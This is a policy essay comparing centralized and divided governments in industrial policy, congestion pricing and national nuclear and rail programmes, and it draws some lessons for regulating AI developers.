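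The drive also shows what centralized power can do. According to Lane, it became possible after Park gave himself autocratic powers in late 1972 and foreign capital became available. Subsidized "policy loans", with interest rates averaging five percentage points below the benchmark, made up half of all domestic credit. Before the drive, export incentives had been much the same for every industry, so the government had rewarded firms that could sell abroad without deciding what they should sell. During the drive, it bet heavily on particular products.

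To find out what the bet achieved, Lane compared the targeted industries with the rest of manufacturing before and after 1973. Leaving out his additional controls, the model is:

ln y = α + τ + βT + ε

Here y is an industry's output in a given year, α covers lasting differences between industries, τ covers effects common to all industries that year, and ε is error. T is 1 for a targeted industry and 0 for any other. Lane estimated β separately for each year, so it measures how far the targeted industries had pulled ahead of the others since 1972. If output in the two groups moved together before the drive and diverged afterwards, the drive is a plausible cause of the divergence.

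Output in the targeted industries grew by over 100% more than output elsewhere, and labour productivity ended up more than 15% higher. Investment in other industries did not fall as a result. Firms that bought steel, chemicals and parts from the targeted industries also grew, and some became strong exporters only in the 1980s, after the government had withdrawn most of the support.

Officials may have picked industries that were about to take off anyway, particularly since they borrowed much of the list from Japan. The foreign lenders' doubts count against this, and Lane also found a similar pattern when he compared Korean industries with the same industries in other countries. The study is strong evidence that a determined government can build an industry. It is much weaker evidence that a government should, because Lane didn't add up what the drive cost or work out whether it left South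 Korea as a whole better off.

Japan's record looks worse. *Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan (1955-1990)* (Beason and Weinstein, 1993) compared how much help different sectors received and found that a disproportionate amount went to slow-growing ones, with no sign that it raised productivity. *Growth, Productivity, and Policy Instruments During the Lost Decade* (Pinkovskiy, 2008), a replication for the 1990s, explains that the original study compared each sector's support with the average because a government that picks winners has to treat them better than other sectors. Labour and capital did move towards the favoured sectors, but those sectors tended to be politically influential and have poor productivity growth. The replication found no robust link between support and growth either. Mining, for example, got by far the largest tax breaks while its output shrank.

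These correlations are hard to interpret because governments may support industries that are already struggling, so poor performance doesn't show that the support did harm. A government trying to correct market failures would help industries struggling because of them, but so would a government rewarding its friends. Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024), in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, show that older studies of this kind can't distinguish between the two. They find that newer studies, which use more careful methods to identify cause and effect, are generally more favourable to industrial policy. But these studies mostly test whether a policy moved resources where the government wanted them, and Juhász and colleagues make clear that this is only part of success. A policy could build up the steel industry, for example, when the market failure is in pharmaceuticals.

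Beason and Weinstein haven't shown that Japanese industrial policy failed, but the tilt towards politically influential sectors fits poorly with Johnson's picture of officials who planned for the whole economy while politicians stayed out of the way. The ministry's judgement was uneven even in advanced industries. It favoured a few large-scale producers in aircraft, petrochemicals and computers, and Shimamoto (2021), in *Unintended consequences of industrial policy*, finds that the results differed greatly between the three industries.

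Export discipline also explains less about Japan than about South Korea, because Japanese growth was "investment-led, not export-led", in the words of the economic historian Carl Mosk. Competition at home is a likely reason many Japanese firms stayed efficient.

China has tried steering on the largest scale. *Industrial Policy in China* (Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, 2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper, puts the cost of the country's cash subsidies, tax benefits, cheap credit and cheap land at about 4% of GDP a year. It estimates that industrial policy lowers China's productivity by about 1.2% by misallocating labour and capital. Subsidies lead some firms to produce too much, while trade and regulatory barriers hold others back. The 1.2% is a reduction in the level of productivity, not a loss that grows each year, and it covers only misallocation. If Chinese firms are learning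 as Korean firms did, some of the benefits may not have appeared yet.

Juhász and colleagues argue that governments don't need to be good at picking winners as long as they can stop supporting losers. The American government lost money on its loan guarantee to Solyndra, a maker of solar cells, but a similar one saved Tesla. By this standard, it is worrying that Rhodium Group's *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* (2026) finds that Beijing is extending its support to more of the economy despite mounting pressure at home and abroad. Rhodium wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce, whose members compete with Chinese firms, but the IMF, which has less of a stake, also recommends that China scale back its support.

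### The failures that attract fewer books

Johnson, Amsden and Wade wrote about countries that had already succeeded. Suppose forty poor countries adopt the same industrial policy, it has no effect, and each country has a 10% chance of growing quickly for other reasons. About four would grow quickly. Scholars who studied only those four would find confident ministries and many subsidized industries, and would mistakenly credit the policy for the growth.

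Nearly every government has had an industrial policy of some kind, so there were many attempts besides the East Asian ones. VoxDev's *Manufacturing revolutions* notes that industrial policies in Latin America and Africa have a reputation for being lacklustre, and that officials and their friends often used them to enrich themselves. Economists have also studied these countries, but the successes have shaped the theory. Sah observed that most developing countries were highly centralized, so if centralization were enough, many more of them would have succeeded as South Korea did.

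Turkey, a less successful case, also had large industrial groups, but they got their technology from foreign partners in joint ventures and had little reason to develop their own, according to *Engineering Economy*. The Korean government pushed its conglomerates to do their own research. This difference fits Amsden's argument about discipline, although one pair of countries can't rule out other explanations.

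Chinese cities are a better sample, because there are hundreds of them under one national government and they include plenty of failures. *Decoding China's Industrial Policies* (Fang, Li and Lu, 2025; summarized in *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies* from Stanford's SCCEI) finds that cities often copy each other's choice of industries, and that firms in the cities that copy have lower revenues, profits and productivity. Cities do better when they build on what they are already good at, so much of the useful knowledge is local even in a centralized country.

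South Korea also had an unusual incentive to be strict. Its leaders expected an invasion from the North, and Lane thinks this threat kept the drive coherent and stopped lobbyists from shaping the list of industries. A government that copied Park's ministries and his control of credit might well waste the money if its survival didn't depend on spending it well.

### From promoting an industry to regulating it

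Unlike MITI, an AI regulator usually wants companies to be more careful or to not build something, and it finds out much more slowly whether its decisions were right.

Export figures come in every month. They depend on foreign buyers, who have no interest in making a ministry's plans look good and whom a Korean firm can't lobby. The figures can mislead, since a firm may sell abroad at a loss and recover the money from customers in its protected home market. Still, officials who had backed a hopeless shipyard would probably discover their mistake within a few years.

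Suppose that a good exporter meets its target in 80% of months and a bad one in 50%, with each month independent of the others. The good exporter is then about 18 times as likely as the bad one to meet its target in exactly ten months out of twelve. Now suppose that good safety rules leave a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, and bad rules a 5% chance. The chance of ten years without an accident is 90% under the good rules and 60% under the bad ones, so that record is only 1.5 times as likely under the good rules. A regulator would need about 70 accident-free years to get evidence as strong as one year of export figures. An accident would be more informative, but the regulator is trying to prevent accidents.

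Slow harms are also hard to detect because they don't begin on a particular day. If people gradually stopped checking the advice they got from AI systems, officials could not say when a rule had failed, and they could blame the change on schools, phones or something else. The East Asian approach should work better for AI harms that are frequent and easy to count, such as fraud or the rejection of qualified job applicants by a faulty hiring tool. A regulator can compare companies on these month by month and act against the worst.

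Regulators can try to gather their own evidence of rare dangers by testing models before release and requiring companies to report near misses. This is much better than waiting for a disaster. But the government or the developer has to decide what to test for, and both may overlook the same danger. Park's officials didn't have to anticipate every flaw in a ship, because the buyers would notice.

Information from companies is as valuable to an AI regulator as it was to MITI, but AI companies have less reason to provide it. A Korean shipbuilder that told officials about a problem might get a loan or a training scheme, whereas an AI developer that reports a dangerous capability may face a delay or a ban. Juhász and colleagues use embedded autonomy as a model for regulation in which officials and firms repeatedly exchange information and adjust their plans. This works best when both want the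 same result. When they don't, the regulator also needs the right to inspect, protection for employees who speak up, and lighter penalties for companies that report problems early. It also needs some independence, which Japan's nuclear regulator lacked, from any ministry whose job is to make the industry grow.

The need for competent staff carries over most easily to AI governance. An AI regulator must be able to read a developer's test results and notice what is missing, much as MITI's officials had to judge a plan for a steelworks. The hardest items for it to match on the scale Evans and Rauch used are probably pay relative to private managers and the chance of a long career.

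AI regulators can also use threats, but few governments outside countries such as China, where the state supports its AI firms, can threaten to withhold loans, because most leading developers raise their money from investors and customers. The nearest substitute is the power to keep a model off the market. As in South Korea, the threat is more believable when other firms could take over the business, and a government that depends on one or two developers for its own software or defence may hesitate to carry it out. Even a divided legislature can give an agency this power by law if its members manage to agree once, so the agency doesn't need a president with Park's powers.

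## Does congestion pricing show that strong governments do better?

Economists favour charging for crowded roads because each extra car slows the others, and drivers have no reason to take that into account unless they pay for it. Voters resist because they would pay for something they now get free, and the time an average driver saves is usually worth less than the toll.

Singapore introduced congestion pricing in 1975, and most cities still don't have it. According to Theseira's *Congestion Control in Singapore*, a common explanation is that Singapore's government is in firm control and its public generally complies. If so, congestion pricing may be a good policy that divided governments can't bring themselves to adopt. This claim is unusually easy to check, because very different kinds of governments have tried the policy and can measure its effect on traffic.

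### Singapore's three systems

After Singapore became independent in 1965, jobs in the city centre grew nearly fivefold while road space only doubled. A government committee formed in 1973 proposed a charge, and the Area Licensing Scheme began on 2 June 1975. Between 7:30 and 9:30 a.m., a car carrying fewer than four people had to display a S$3 daily licence to enter the centre.

Parliament didn't have to approve the scheme. The Road Traffic Act already let the minister make rules about traffic, and Theseira found no record that anyone amended it for the scheme. As of 2020, when Theseira was writing, the minister could still change the tolls by publishing a notice in the *Government Gazette* and presenting it to Parliament afterwards as a formality. No independent regulator oversaw the prices.

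The planners wanted to cut car traffic in the charged hours by about 25%, but it fell by 76%, from 32,421 cars a morning to 7,727. Some drivers set off earlier, and traffic rose by 22% in the half hour before charging began. Others crowded onto the roads around the zone or switched to exempt types of vehicle. Economists generally concluded that the charge was too high. One of them argued in 1988 that the scheme had left people worse off, once the inconvenience of rearranging their mornings was included.

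The government considered the scheme a success. It extended the charged hours to 10:15 and raised the price in steps to S$5 by 1980. The price didn't return to S$3 until 1989. Theseira suggests that officials may have wanted free-flowing traffic, whatever target they had announced. If so, they succeeded, but they never published an estimate of whether it was worth the cost to drivers.

Electronic Road Pricing replaced the paper licences in 1998. Overhead gantries charged a car each time it passed, whereas a licence had covered the whole day. That change alone seems to have cut traffic in the centre by another 10% to 15%, even though the tolls were lower.

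Officials set the tolls by watching speeds. As more cars join a road, the number getting through each hour rises until the road is nearly full, and then drops as everyone slows down. Officials try to keep traffic just short of that point, which they put at 45 to 65 km/h on expressways and 20 to 30 km/h in the centre. Every three months they can raise the toll where traffic is too slow and lower it where the road is emptier than it needs to be. From 2005 to 2014 average peak speeds stayed within both ranges, although the number of private cars grew by a third. (The government was also improving roads throughout the period.)

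This is a much better method than the guesswork of 1975, but it only tests whether the tolls produce the target speeds, not whether those speeds are the right ones. Theseira found no official study of that question, and outsiders could hardly do one because the government had released little data.

The third system, satellite-based pricing, has taken much longer. A government-linked company was developing it in 2002. The government finished testing the technology in 2012, awarded a S$556 million contract in 2016 and originally planned to launch it in 2020. It is now due to begin on 1 January 2027.

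Officials planned to put a device in every car so that they could create a new charging zone in software without building a gantry. But tall buildings interfere with satellite signals, so the centre still needs roadside equipment, and Theseira could not tell whether the system would be any cheaper to run. Drivers were also supposed to use the device to get traffic information and pay for parking, but most can now do both on their phones. In 2020 the transport authority said it would not change how it charged when the new system arrived.

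The pandemic explains some of the delay, but a government with hardly any veto players can also keep a project going for 25 years, even after some of the reasons for it have weakened. Drivers also have to trust the government's promise to use their location data only in aggregate. The same government had to admit that police could use contact-tracing data collected during the pandemic, despite earlier assurances.

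### Obedience or a bargain?

Theseira argues that Singapore's leaders faced the same resistance as politicians elsewhere and overcame it by bargaining. A growing middle class wanted cars, and the island had little room for them. The government presented road pricing as the way to let more people own a car, since Singapore could hold more cars if tolls kept them off the busiest roads at the busiest times.

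A parliamentary committee that heard from 28 groups in 1989 and 1990 made this argument almost openly. It thought some people wanted a car mainly for prestige or social outings and would leave it at home on working days. It also thought drivers would resent a toll more than a tax on buying a car, because they would pay the toll every day. In 1990 the government capped the number of vehicles and began auctioning ten-year certificates giving the right to own one. When electronic pricing began in 1998, the minister said clearer roads might allow more certificates, and the government changed its car taxes to calm fears that driving would cost more overall.

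The government can no longer offer that bargain, because it has allowed no growth in the number of cars since 2018. Theseira expects it to need a new argument if it wants to extend road pricing. He also thinks that tolls that change from minute to minute might require a new law. With its secure majority, the government could easily pass one, but it would have to defend the law in a public debate, and he suspects this has helped discourage it from trying.

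This is good evidence that the government bargained, but nobody tested whether the public would have refused the tolls otherwise. The bargain over car ownership also explains the expansion of the 1990s better than the 1975 launch. In 1975 the government's main concession was car parks outside the zone with shuttle buses into it. Few Singaporeans owned cars then, so the charge fell on a small and fairly rich minority. A government with more veto players might also have introduced the charge under those conditions.

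### Stockholm tries it first and votes afterwards

Singapore is an exception among the cities that charge. *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Eliasson, 2014) lists seven others that had introduced some kind of charge or permit since 2001, all in European democracies. Stockholm is the best-studied of these.

Before the 2002 election, Stockholm's Social Democratic mayor publicly promised not to introduce tolls in the next term. But the Social Democrats needed the Green party's support to form a national government, and the Greens demanded a full-scale trial of congestion charges in return. According to the official who ran the trial, the national party more or less forced it on the local one. Opponents called for a referendum because they were sure they would win, and the politicians agreed to hold it after the trial. So Sweden also used central power against local wishes, but the politicians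 who did so had to face the voters within four years.

The trial ran for seven months from January 2006. Drivers paid €1 to €2, depending on the hour, each time they crossed a ring of 18 charging points around the inner city. The planners had aimed for 10% to 15% less traffic and got about 22% less, which reduced congestion by 30% to 50%. In September, 53% of Stockholm's voters chose to keep the charge. A centre-right coalition won elections the same day and, although its parties had opposed the trial, brought the charge back in 2007.

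The date of the vote probably decided the result, since a referendum in 2005 would almost certainly have rejected congestion pricing. In *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, Eliasson (2014) compares six surveys and finds that support was 43% in 2004, fell to 34% just before the trial, rose to 53% four months into it, and reached 68% by 2011.

Eliasson finds that only a small part of the change in support came from people seeing the charge work. Opinions about how well it worked barely moved after 2006, while support kept rising. Support more than tripled from its lowest point among people who thought the charge had no effect, and rose from 15% to 53% among drivers who paid often. Eliasson suggests that many people prefer whatever arrangement they are used to.

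This is a weakness of trying a policy first and voting afterwards. The trial gives voters evidence, but it also gets them used to the policy, which could help a harmful policy survive a vote. Stockholm's politicians reduced this risk by switching the charge off before the referendum, so voters could compare the roads with and without it. They also paid for an evaluation that produced almost 30 reports on subjects from traffic and emissions to taxis.

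Measurements were essential because drivers underreported how much they had changed their behaviour. Their survey answers implied a fall of 5% to 10% in private car trips across the ring, but the actual fall was around 30%.

The result also depended on who could vote. Some neighbouring municipalities held their own referendums, which had no legal force, and a majority of all the votes combined was against the charge. However, only municipalities with centre-right majorities, where opinion polls showed opposition to the charge, held these referendums, so the combined total doesn't fairly represent the region either.

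### New York's many vetoes

New York needed agreement from far more people. The state legislature passed a law in 2019 to charge drivers entering Manhattan below 60th Street. The toll also needed federal approval, which stalled during Donald Trump's first term and came through under President Biden. In June 2024, a few weeks before the toll was due to begin, Governor Kathy Hochul paused it indefinitely. Environmental and transit groups sued, and ABC News' *NY judge denies governor’s bid to toss lawsuits* reports that a judge let their cases go ahead that September. After the November elections, Hochul revived the toll at $9, down from the planned $15, and it began on 5 January 2025.

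The state had originally hoped to start the toll in 2021. The toll raised $562 million in its first year, according to TTNews' *Federal Judge Backs MTA in New York Congestion Toll Case*, so at that rate the four-year delay cost subways and buses more than $2 billion. People also lost time in traffic.

Once it started, the toll worked about as its supporters had hoped. About 11% fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year. A working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) compared Manhattan with the centres of other American cities and estimated that traffic in the zone was roughly 10% to 15% faster in the early months.

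Six weeks after the toll began, the new Trump administration withdrew federal approval, and it later threatened to withhold highway money unless New York switched off the cameras. Hochul and the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), the state agency that collects the toll, refused and went to court. In March 2026 Judge Lewis Liman, a Trump appointee, ruled against the administration. Streetsblog NYC's *Federal Judge Rules Trump Can’t Kill Congestion Pricing* (2026) explains that he found a transportation secretary has no inherent power to end an approved project alone, and that the agreement with the MTA left the toll's future to New York. "The democratic process worked," he wrote, though CBS News notes that he did not rule out other attempts to end the toll.

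In July 2026 a federal appeals court rejected a separate challenge from two suburban counties. According to Law360's *2nd Circ. Rejects Bid To End NYC's Congestion Pricing*, the counties had claimed that the toll was discriminatory and restricted drivers' right to travel.

The administration's own appeal is still open. *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King* (Colon, 2026) describes the administration's newer argument that an agency can always reconsider an approval it has given. If the appeals court accepts this, any project that needs federal permission will be less secure. *MTA Lawyer To Judge* (Meyer and Colon, 2026) reported on 30 November that the toll was still in force and that the MTA had successfully defended it in nine lawsuits.

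The federal position had become confusing by then. On 18 November the government offered cities $100 million for projects to reduce congestion, including road pricing. *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC* (Nessen, 2026) reports that the MTA's chairman called this a remarkable about-face. The offer may not be a change of policy, though. Meyer and Colon point out that the law requires the government to let cities apply for such projects but not to fund any, and that officials later deleted the words about pricing from the online announcement.

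### Two cities that don't fit

Hong Kong's experience suggests that central authority is not enough to bring in road pricing. Its colonial government answered to London and had no elected legislature to stop it. From 1983 to 1985 it tested electronic pricing on about 2,500 vehicles, more than a decade before Singapore installed its gantries. The technology worked well, but the government did not adopt road pricing after the trial.

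The government nevertheless dropped the idea. The new district boards, which could only give advice, mostly opposed it, and drivers disliked the thought of officials recording their journeys. The need also seemed less urgent, because a recession and a steep rise in car taxes in 1982 had reduced traffic. This case supports Theseira's argument about bargaining. Singapore told its people that tolls would let more of them own cars, while Hong Kong had just made cars more expensive to own and then asked drivers to pay more to use them.

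Gothenburg, Sweden's second city, has the opposite problem, because it kept a charge that its voters had rejected. In 2009 the city council backed a package of transport projects partly funded by a congestion charge, which began in 2013. Only 27% of residents supported the charge just before it started. Börjesson reports in *Long-Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* that 55% voted to abolish it in an advisory referendum in September 2014. The politicians kept it because they had already committed the money. Less than four months after the vote they raised the peak charge by 22%, again to help fund the package.

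The largest project was a railway tunnel costing about €2 billion, with estimated benefits of only 45 cents for every euro spent. A driver who pays a €2 toll and saves five minutes, worth €1 to her, is €1 worse off until the city spends her toll. If the city spends it on something worth €2 to her, she ends up €1 ahead. At the tunnel's 45 cents per euro, she gets back 90 cents and is still 10 cents worse off. In practice, many drivers got back less than that, because the tunnel mainly benefits commuters from other municipalities.

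Börjesson finds that the charge itself cut traffic across the boundary by about 12% and that its benefits to society exceeded its costs. But most residents were worse off, and so many parties had negotiated the package that nobody could easily change it when new estimates of costs and benefits appeared. Future toll revenue also had to repay the loans for decades. Tsebelis's theory predicts this kind of stability where there are many veto players.

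### Where central power made a difference

Central authority's clearest advantage is speed. Singapore went from a new committee to a working charge in about two years. New York took almost six years after its law passed, and Stockholm had debated tolls since the early 1990s. The cities differed in how many people could block a charge, and in whether the government found something to offer those who wanted to block it. Technical skill explains little of the difference in speed, because all the cities could build a working system, including Hong Kong, which never used its own.

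Singapore also overshot its target by much more than Stockholm did, partly because it went first. Stockholm's planners could study Singapore and London. They also had a computer model of the city's traffic, which predicted a fall of 16% over the charged day. The actual fall was about 20%. Singapore's planners had nothing similar in 1975, so their first price is weak evidence against centralized government. Their decision to raise the price after seeing the result is more telling.

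Since 1998 Singapore has been much better than Stockholm at adjusting its tolls. Its officials revise the tolls every quarter, and they cut them to zero for several months during the pandemic. Stockholm left its charge unchanged for ten years. In 2016 it raised the peak rate by 75% and extended the charge to a bypass, and support then fell from over 70% to 60%. Börjesson advises cities to keep the design and level of the charge constant, since support declines with revisions. That advice is politically sensible, but a city that follows it may have to keep a badly set toll.

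Accountability seems to have mattered most for evaluation. Stockholm's politicians needed evidence that voters would believe, so outsiders know a great deal about what the charge did. Singapore's officials had no referendum to prepare for, and they collected plenty of data for their own use but released very little. Singapore may well have the best-run road pricing in the world, but the published evidence isn't good enough to tell.

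Singapore's congestion charge has lasted for fifty years because the same party has governed throughout and has wanted to keep it, although a minister could quickly repeal the rules. New York's charge has survived a hostile president because he couldn't repeal it alone. The division of power that delayed the toll for years now protects it. Divided power can protect a policy just as well when most voters oppose it, as in Gothenburg.

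Five cities are too few to separate all these influences, and none is a pure case. Sweden's national government pushed Stockholm into its trial, and Singapore's government consulted the public more than its reputation suggests.

### Why a toll is an easier problem than AI

A government can find out within weeks whether a toll reduces traffic. If the number of cars entering a city normally varies by about 5% from day to day, a fall of 20% is obvious almost at once. A regulator trying to prevent a rare AI disaster can't tell so quickly whether a rule is working. Stockholm's seven-month trial was long enough to judge a toll, but a trial of a lax rule on dangerous models would most likely end after seven months without an accident. Voters would get used to the rule without learning much about the risk.

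Mistakes about tolls are also easy to undo. If the price is too high, some people make fewer or less convenient trips until officials lower it. Stockholm turned its system off and then on again a year later. A government can't turn off an AI model once the developer has let anyone download it, because copies will remain on computers around the world. The ability to act fast and adjust later is therefore worth less for AI than for traffic when the first mistake could be permanent.

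A city can also run a toll without help from its neighbours. Drivers can't avoid Manhattan's toll by registering their cars in another state, but a developer might avoid one country's AI rules by moving to another. New York's success therefore doesn't show that one country could control a danger that crosses borders. Singapore has relied mainly on voluntary guidance for AI, so its success with tolls doesn't mean that its government would be equally forceful there.

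Drivers' attempts to avoid the charge may hold a more useful lesson for AI. In 1975 Singapore's planners set the charge to start at 7:30 in the morning, and about 1,200 more cars a day entered the centre in the half hour before. AI developers have at least as much reason to avoid strict rules. If those rules apply only to models above a certain size, some companies will build models just below it, and a regulator that counts only the larger models will think the rules are working better than they are. Singapore's planners noticed the early drivers because they also counted cars outside the charged hours.

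## What did fast national technology programmes gain and risk?

A country that builds dozens of nuclear reactors has to live with their design for half a century. France made that commitment in the 1970s, and China made a similar one after 2008, when it began building most of the world's high-speed railways. Central direction helped both countries build much faster than others, but each later discovered a flaw that many of its sites shared.

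### France builds 58 reactors

In 1974, after the price of oil quadrupled, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer's government decided to order about 13 gigawatts (GW) of reactors within two years, more than four times the nuclear capacity France then had. Grubler (2009), in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, calls the programme the most successful of its kind in any industrialized country. France built 58 reactors, which supplied close to 80% of its electricity by 2000. About three-quarters of the capacity came into service in the 1980s.

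Very few people made the decisions. A commission of officials and industry leaders made the main choices, which the government then endorsed. Électricité de France (EDF), the state utility, ordered the reactors and managed their construction. Many of those involved belonged to the same small corps of elite state engineers. François Mitterrand campaigned for president in 1981 on a promise to halt new orders until the country had held a debate and a referendum. After he won, the debate shrank to two days in parliament, and the programme continued on a smaller scale.

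France had its own reactor design, but in 1970 it chose an American one from Westinghouse that other utilities had already tested. EDF then built reactors in series and refused to change the design partway through a series. When an engineer had a good idea, EDF's head, Marcel Boiteux, saved it for the next series, saying "right now, we change nothing".

| Series | Design | Reactors | Average months to build |
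|---|---|---|---|
| CP0, CP1 and CP2 | Westinghouse, 900 MW | 34 | 65 |
| P4 | Westinghouse, 1,300 MW | 8 | 78 |
| P'4 | Westinghouse with French changes, 1,300 MW | 12 | 90 |
| N4 | New French design, 1,500 MW | 4 | 126 |

France's 58 reactors took an average of 76 months to build, compared with 108 for a large sample of American reactors. In the United States, dozens of utilities ordered from several manufacturers, and opponents could fight a plant in licensing hearings and in court. Local governments could sometimes effectively veto a plant. The Shoreham plant on Long Island was complete by the mid-1980s but never sold power commercially, because the county and the state refused to help plan an evacuation.

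Litigation was only one of the American industry's problems. Regulators changed their requirements for unfinished plants after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Many utilities also relied on outside engineering firms that were paid whatever the work cost. Grubler cites research showing that builders learned less from experience when the utility and the engineering firm were further apart. EDF had thousands of engineers and managed construction itself, an advantage that came more from capacity than from centralization.

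Nuclear construction costs rose in both France and the United States. Grubler reports an estimate that the real cost of French capacity grew by 4.4% a year between 1974 and 1984, while American costs grew by 10% to 15% a year. Over ten years, those rates add about 50% in France and 160% to 300% in the United States. Grubler calculates that a kilowatt of capacity in the last French series cost more than three times as much as in the first. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012) used newer figures from France's national auditors and found a smaller increase. They also found that builders learned from repeating the same size and type of reactor, so each new design probably lost some of the savings.

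The planners' largest early mistake was overestimating demand. In 1973 the commission forecast that France would use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but it used 430. EDF kept ordering five or six reactors a year in the late 1970s, although demand was already slowing. It ended up with too many reactors and heavy debts, and it promoted electric heating to use up the power. The surplus has looked better since people began to worry about climate change. Still, dozens of American utilities made their own forecasts, so their errors could have differed in size.

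### The same flaw in sixteen reactors

In late 2021 inspectors at the Civaux 1 reactor found cracks in pipes of the safety injection system, which pumps water into the cooling circuit if the circuit leaks. The cause was stress corrosion, in which a metal under strain slowly cracks in a particular chemical environment. Engineers had thought the stainless steel in these pipes was resistant to it. *Stress Corrosion Cracking in French Reactors* (Simon, 2024) reports that the inspectors found the cracks by accident while checking a weld for a different kind of damage.

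EDF then found similar cracks in the three other N4 reactors and in Penly 1, a P'4. France's nuclear safety regulator, ASN, reports that EDF shut down about fifteen reactors or kept them offline longer. Pipe layout was one of the main factors, because in some layouts hot and cold water settle in layers and put extra strain on the welds. The most susceptible reactors were the four N4s and the twelve P'4s, the two series in which French engineers had moved furthest from the American design.

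EDF's nuclear output fell by 23% in 2022, to 279 TWh. RTE (2023), the French grid operator, describes this as the lowest level since 1988. In August, just under 35% of nuclear capacity was available, according to Enerdata's *EDF's power generation in France reached a record low in 2022*. France imported more electricity than it exported for the first time since 1980. The Banque de France estimates that the electricity trade balance worsened by more than €10 billion, mainly because of the nuclear shortfall.

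S&P Global (2023) attributes most of the lost output to the corrosion. But EDF had also already planned long shutdowns to overhaul old reactors, and the pandemic had delayed other maintenance. The losses came at a bad time, since Russia was cutting gas supplies to Europe and a drought had reduced hydropower.

Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which things that should be able to stand in for each other fail together because they share a cause. If each of the 56 reactors France had in 2022 were out of service 10% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least sixteen were out at any given moment would be about 1 in 12,000. Adding a 1% chance that a shared flaw has stopped the sixteen newest raises this to about 1 in 100, but hardly changes the average number out of service. A country that keeps only enough spare power for independent breakdowns will have far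 too little for a shared one. ASN warned in 2013 that France needed margins for such an event.

Defenders of standardization can reply that it also made the problem easier to fix. When EDF found a crack in one reactor, it knew which others to examine. EDF (2022) describes more than 150 site and laboratory examinations on reactors representing every series, which showed where the risk was greatest. EDF could then adopt one repair plan for the whole P'4 series and replace the suspect pipes without waiting to find a crack in each. In 2023 France exported 50 TWh more electricity than it imported, according to RTE. An owner of sixteen reactors of different designs might have needed a separate investigation for each, but would have been less likely to need them all in the same winter.

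This reply doesn't cover the deepest cracks. In early 2023 inspectors found a crack 23 mm deep at Penly 1, in a type of pipe whose wall is 20 to 25 mm thick. The crack was in a weld that builders had repaired twice during construction, according to EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2022*. Simon reports that every crack of 6 mm or more was in a repaired weld. Those repairs differed from plant to plant, so EDF had to check each plant's history as well as the standard design.

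No pipe burst, but the power supply and the public finances suffered. France was also partly protected because it had used several reactor designs. If all 56 reactors had been built with the N4's pipes, the country might have had to choose between running suspect reactors and doing without most of its electricity.

### China builds two-thirds of the world's high-speed rail

China opened its first fully high-speed line, from Beijing to Tianjin, in 2008. By the end of 2017 it had 25,162 km, about two-thirds of the world's total, according to Lawrence, Bullock and Liu (2019), in *China's High-Speed Rail Development*, a World Bank study. A line for trains running at 350 km/h cost about $20.6 million per kilometre on average, and one for 250 km/h about $16.9 million. Lawrence and colleagues put these costs at least 40% below Europe's. An earlier World Bank comparison, which Construction Management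 reported, put California's planned line at about $56 million per kilometre. (The World Bank helped pay for some 2,600 km of the Chinese network, so it has an interest in the programme's reputation.)

Lower wages explain part of the difference, but Lawrence and colleagues put more weight on standard designs and a steady flow of projects. Contractors could afford special machines for making and placing bridge beams because they knew they would reuse them on the next line. Project managers usually stayed until a line was finished and earned bonuses for quality and safety as well as cost.

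The central government approved a national plan and changed it only in formal revisions. Construction of a line usually began within a year of the start of its feasibility study. But the government also needed the provinces' cooperation. Each line belongs to a joint venture between the national railway and the provinces, which have to approve the preliminary design and often contribute land. In 2008 many provinces wanted construction to go faster. As with Singapore's road tolls, the government got cooperation partly by offering something in return.

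Lawrence and colleagues estimate that the programme's network, as it stood in 2015, had an economic return of 8% a year, but many of the slower lines could barely cover their running costs and contributed nothing towards their debts. Being able to commit money for decades also lets a government keep building lines that will never repay it.

### The collision at Wenzhou

On 23 July 2011, lightning damaged signalling equipment near the city of Wenzhou. Railway signals should turn red when they fail, but the damaged equipment left one green. A train had stopped on the track beyond that signal, but the control centre's screens showed the track as empty. The train's driver tried six times to reach the dispatcher, who meanwhile sent a second train down the same track. The second train hit the first at 99 km/h, killing 40 people and injuring 172.

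The official inquiry into the crash blamed 54 people. *Application of a Systems-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis of High-speed Rail Project* (Kawakami, 2014) summarizes its main findings. The institute that designed the signalling had no formal development team for it and did not test it properly. The Ministry of Railways allowed its installation anyway, and local staff failed to warn the second driver in time. Investigators also criticized the ministry for withholding information from the public after the crash, according to Beijing Review (2011). The Independent reported that the government published the findings in late December, more than a month after the deadline.

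Xin (2011), in *Wenzhou train crash 'due to design failures'*, reports that after the crash the ministry recalled the faulty equipment and modified the controls on that line and two others. This was another common-mode flaw, but it was discovered through a fatal collision, whereas French inspectors found theirs before a pipe broke.

The ministry built the railways, ran the trains and regulated their safety, so anyone there who wanted to delay a line for more tests would have been delaying the ministry's own project. Kawakami cites reports that the institute developed the signalling system in six months and that managers had warned operating staff that late trains would reduce their bonuses. He recommends that an independent body certify such equipment. Japan's nuclear industry also lacked this safeguard before the Fukushima accident.

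Dividing responsibility is not enough to make a railway safe. Kawakami draws many of the same lessons from the fatal derailment at Hatfield in 2000, when Britain's privatized track owner left maintenance to contractors. Even in China, three other organizations separated the ministry from the institute that designed the signals. The ministry had the authority to insist on proper tests but knew too little about its suppliers' work.

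### After the crash

The central government responded quickly to the Wenzhou train crash. The railways minister ordered a two-month safety check the next day, and by 10 August the State Council, China's cabinet, had decided to lower train speeds. The government admitted that it had expanded the network too fast and began to revise its plans, according to *Has the Wenzhou Train Crash Derailed China's High-Speed Railway Plan?* (Yang and Cao, 2012).

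In 2013 China abolished its Ministry of Railways. A new state company, China Railway Corporation, took over the trains and most of the construction, and a new National Railway Administration became the safety regulator. Lawrence and colleagues explain the split mainly as a market reform, so it should not be attributed entirely to the Wenzhou crash. The separation between operator and regulator was incomplete. When they wrote in 2019, the company's own safety staff usually did the assessment that allowed a new line to open.

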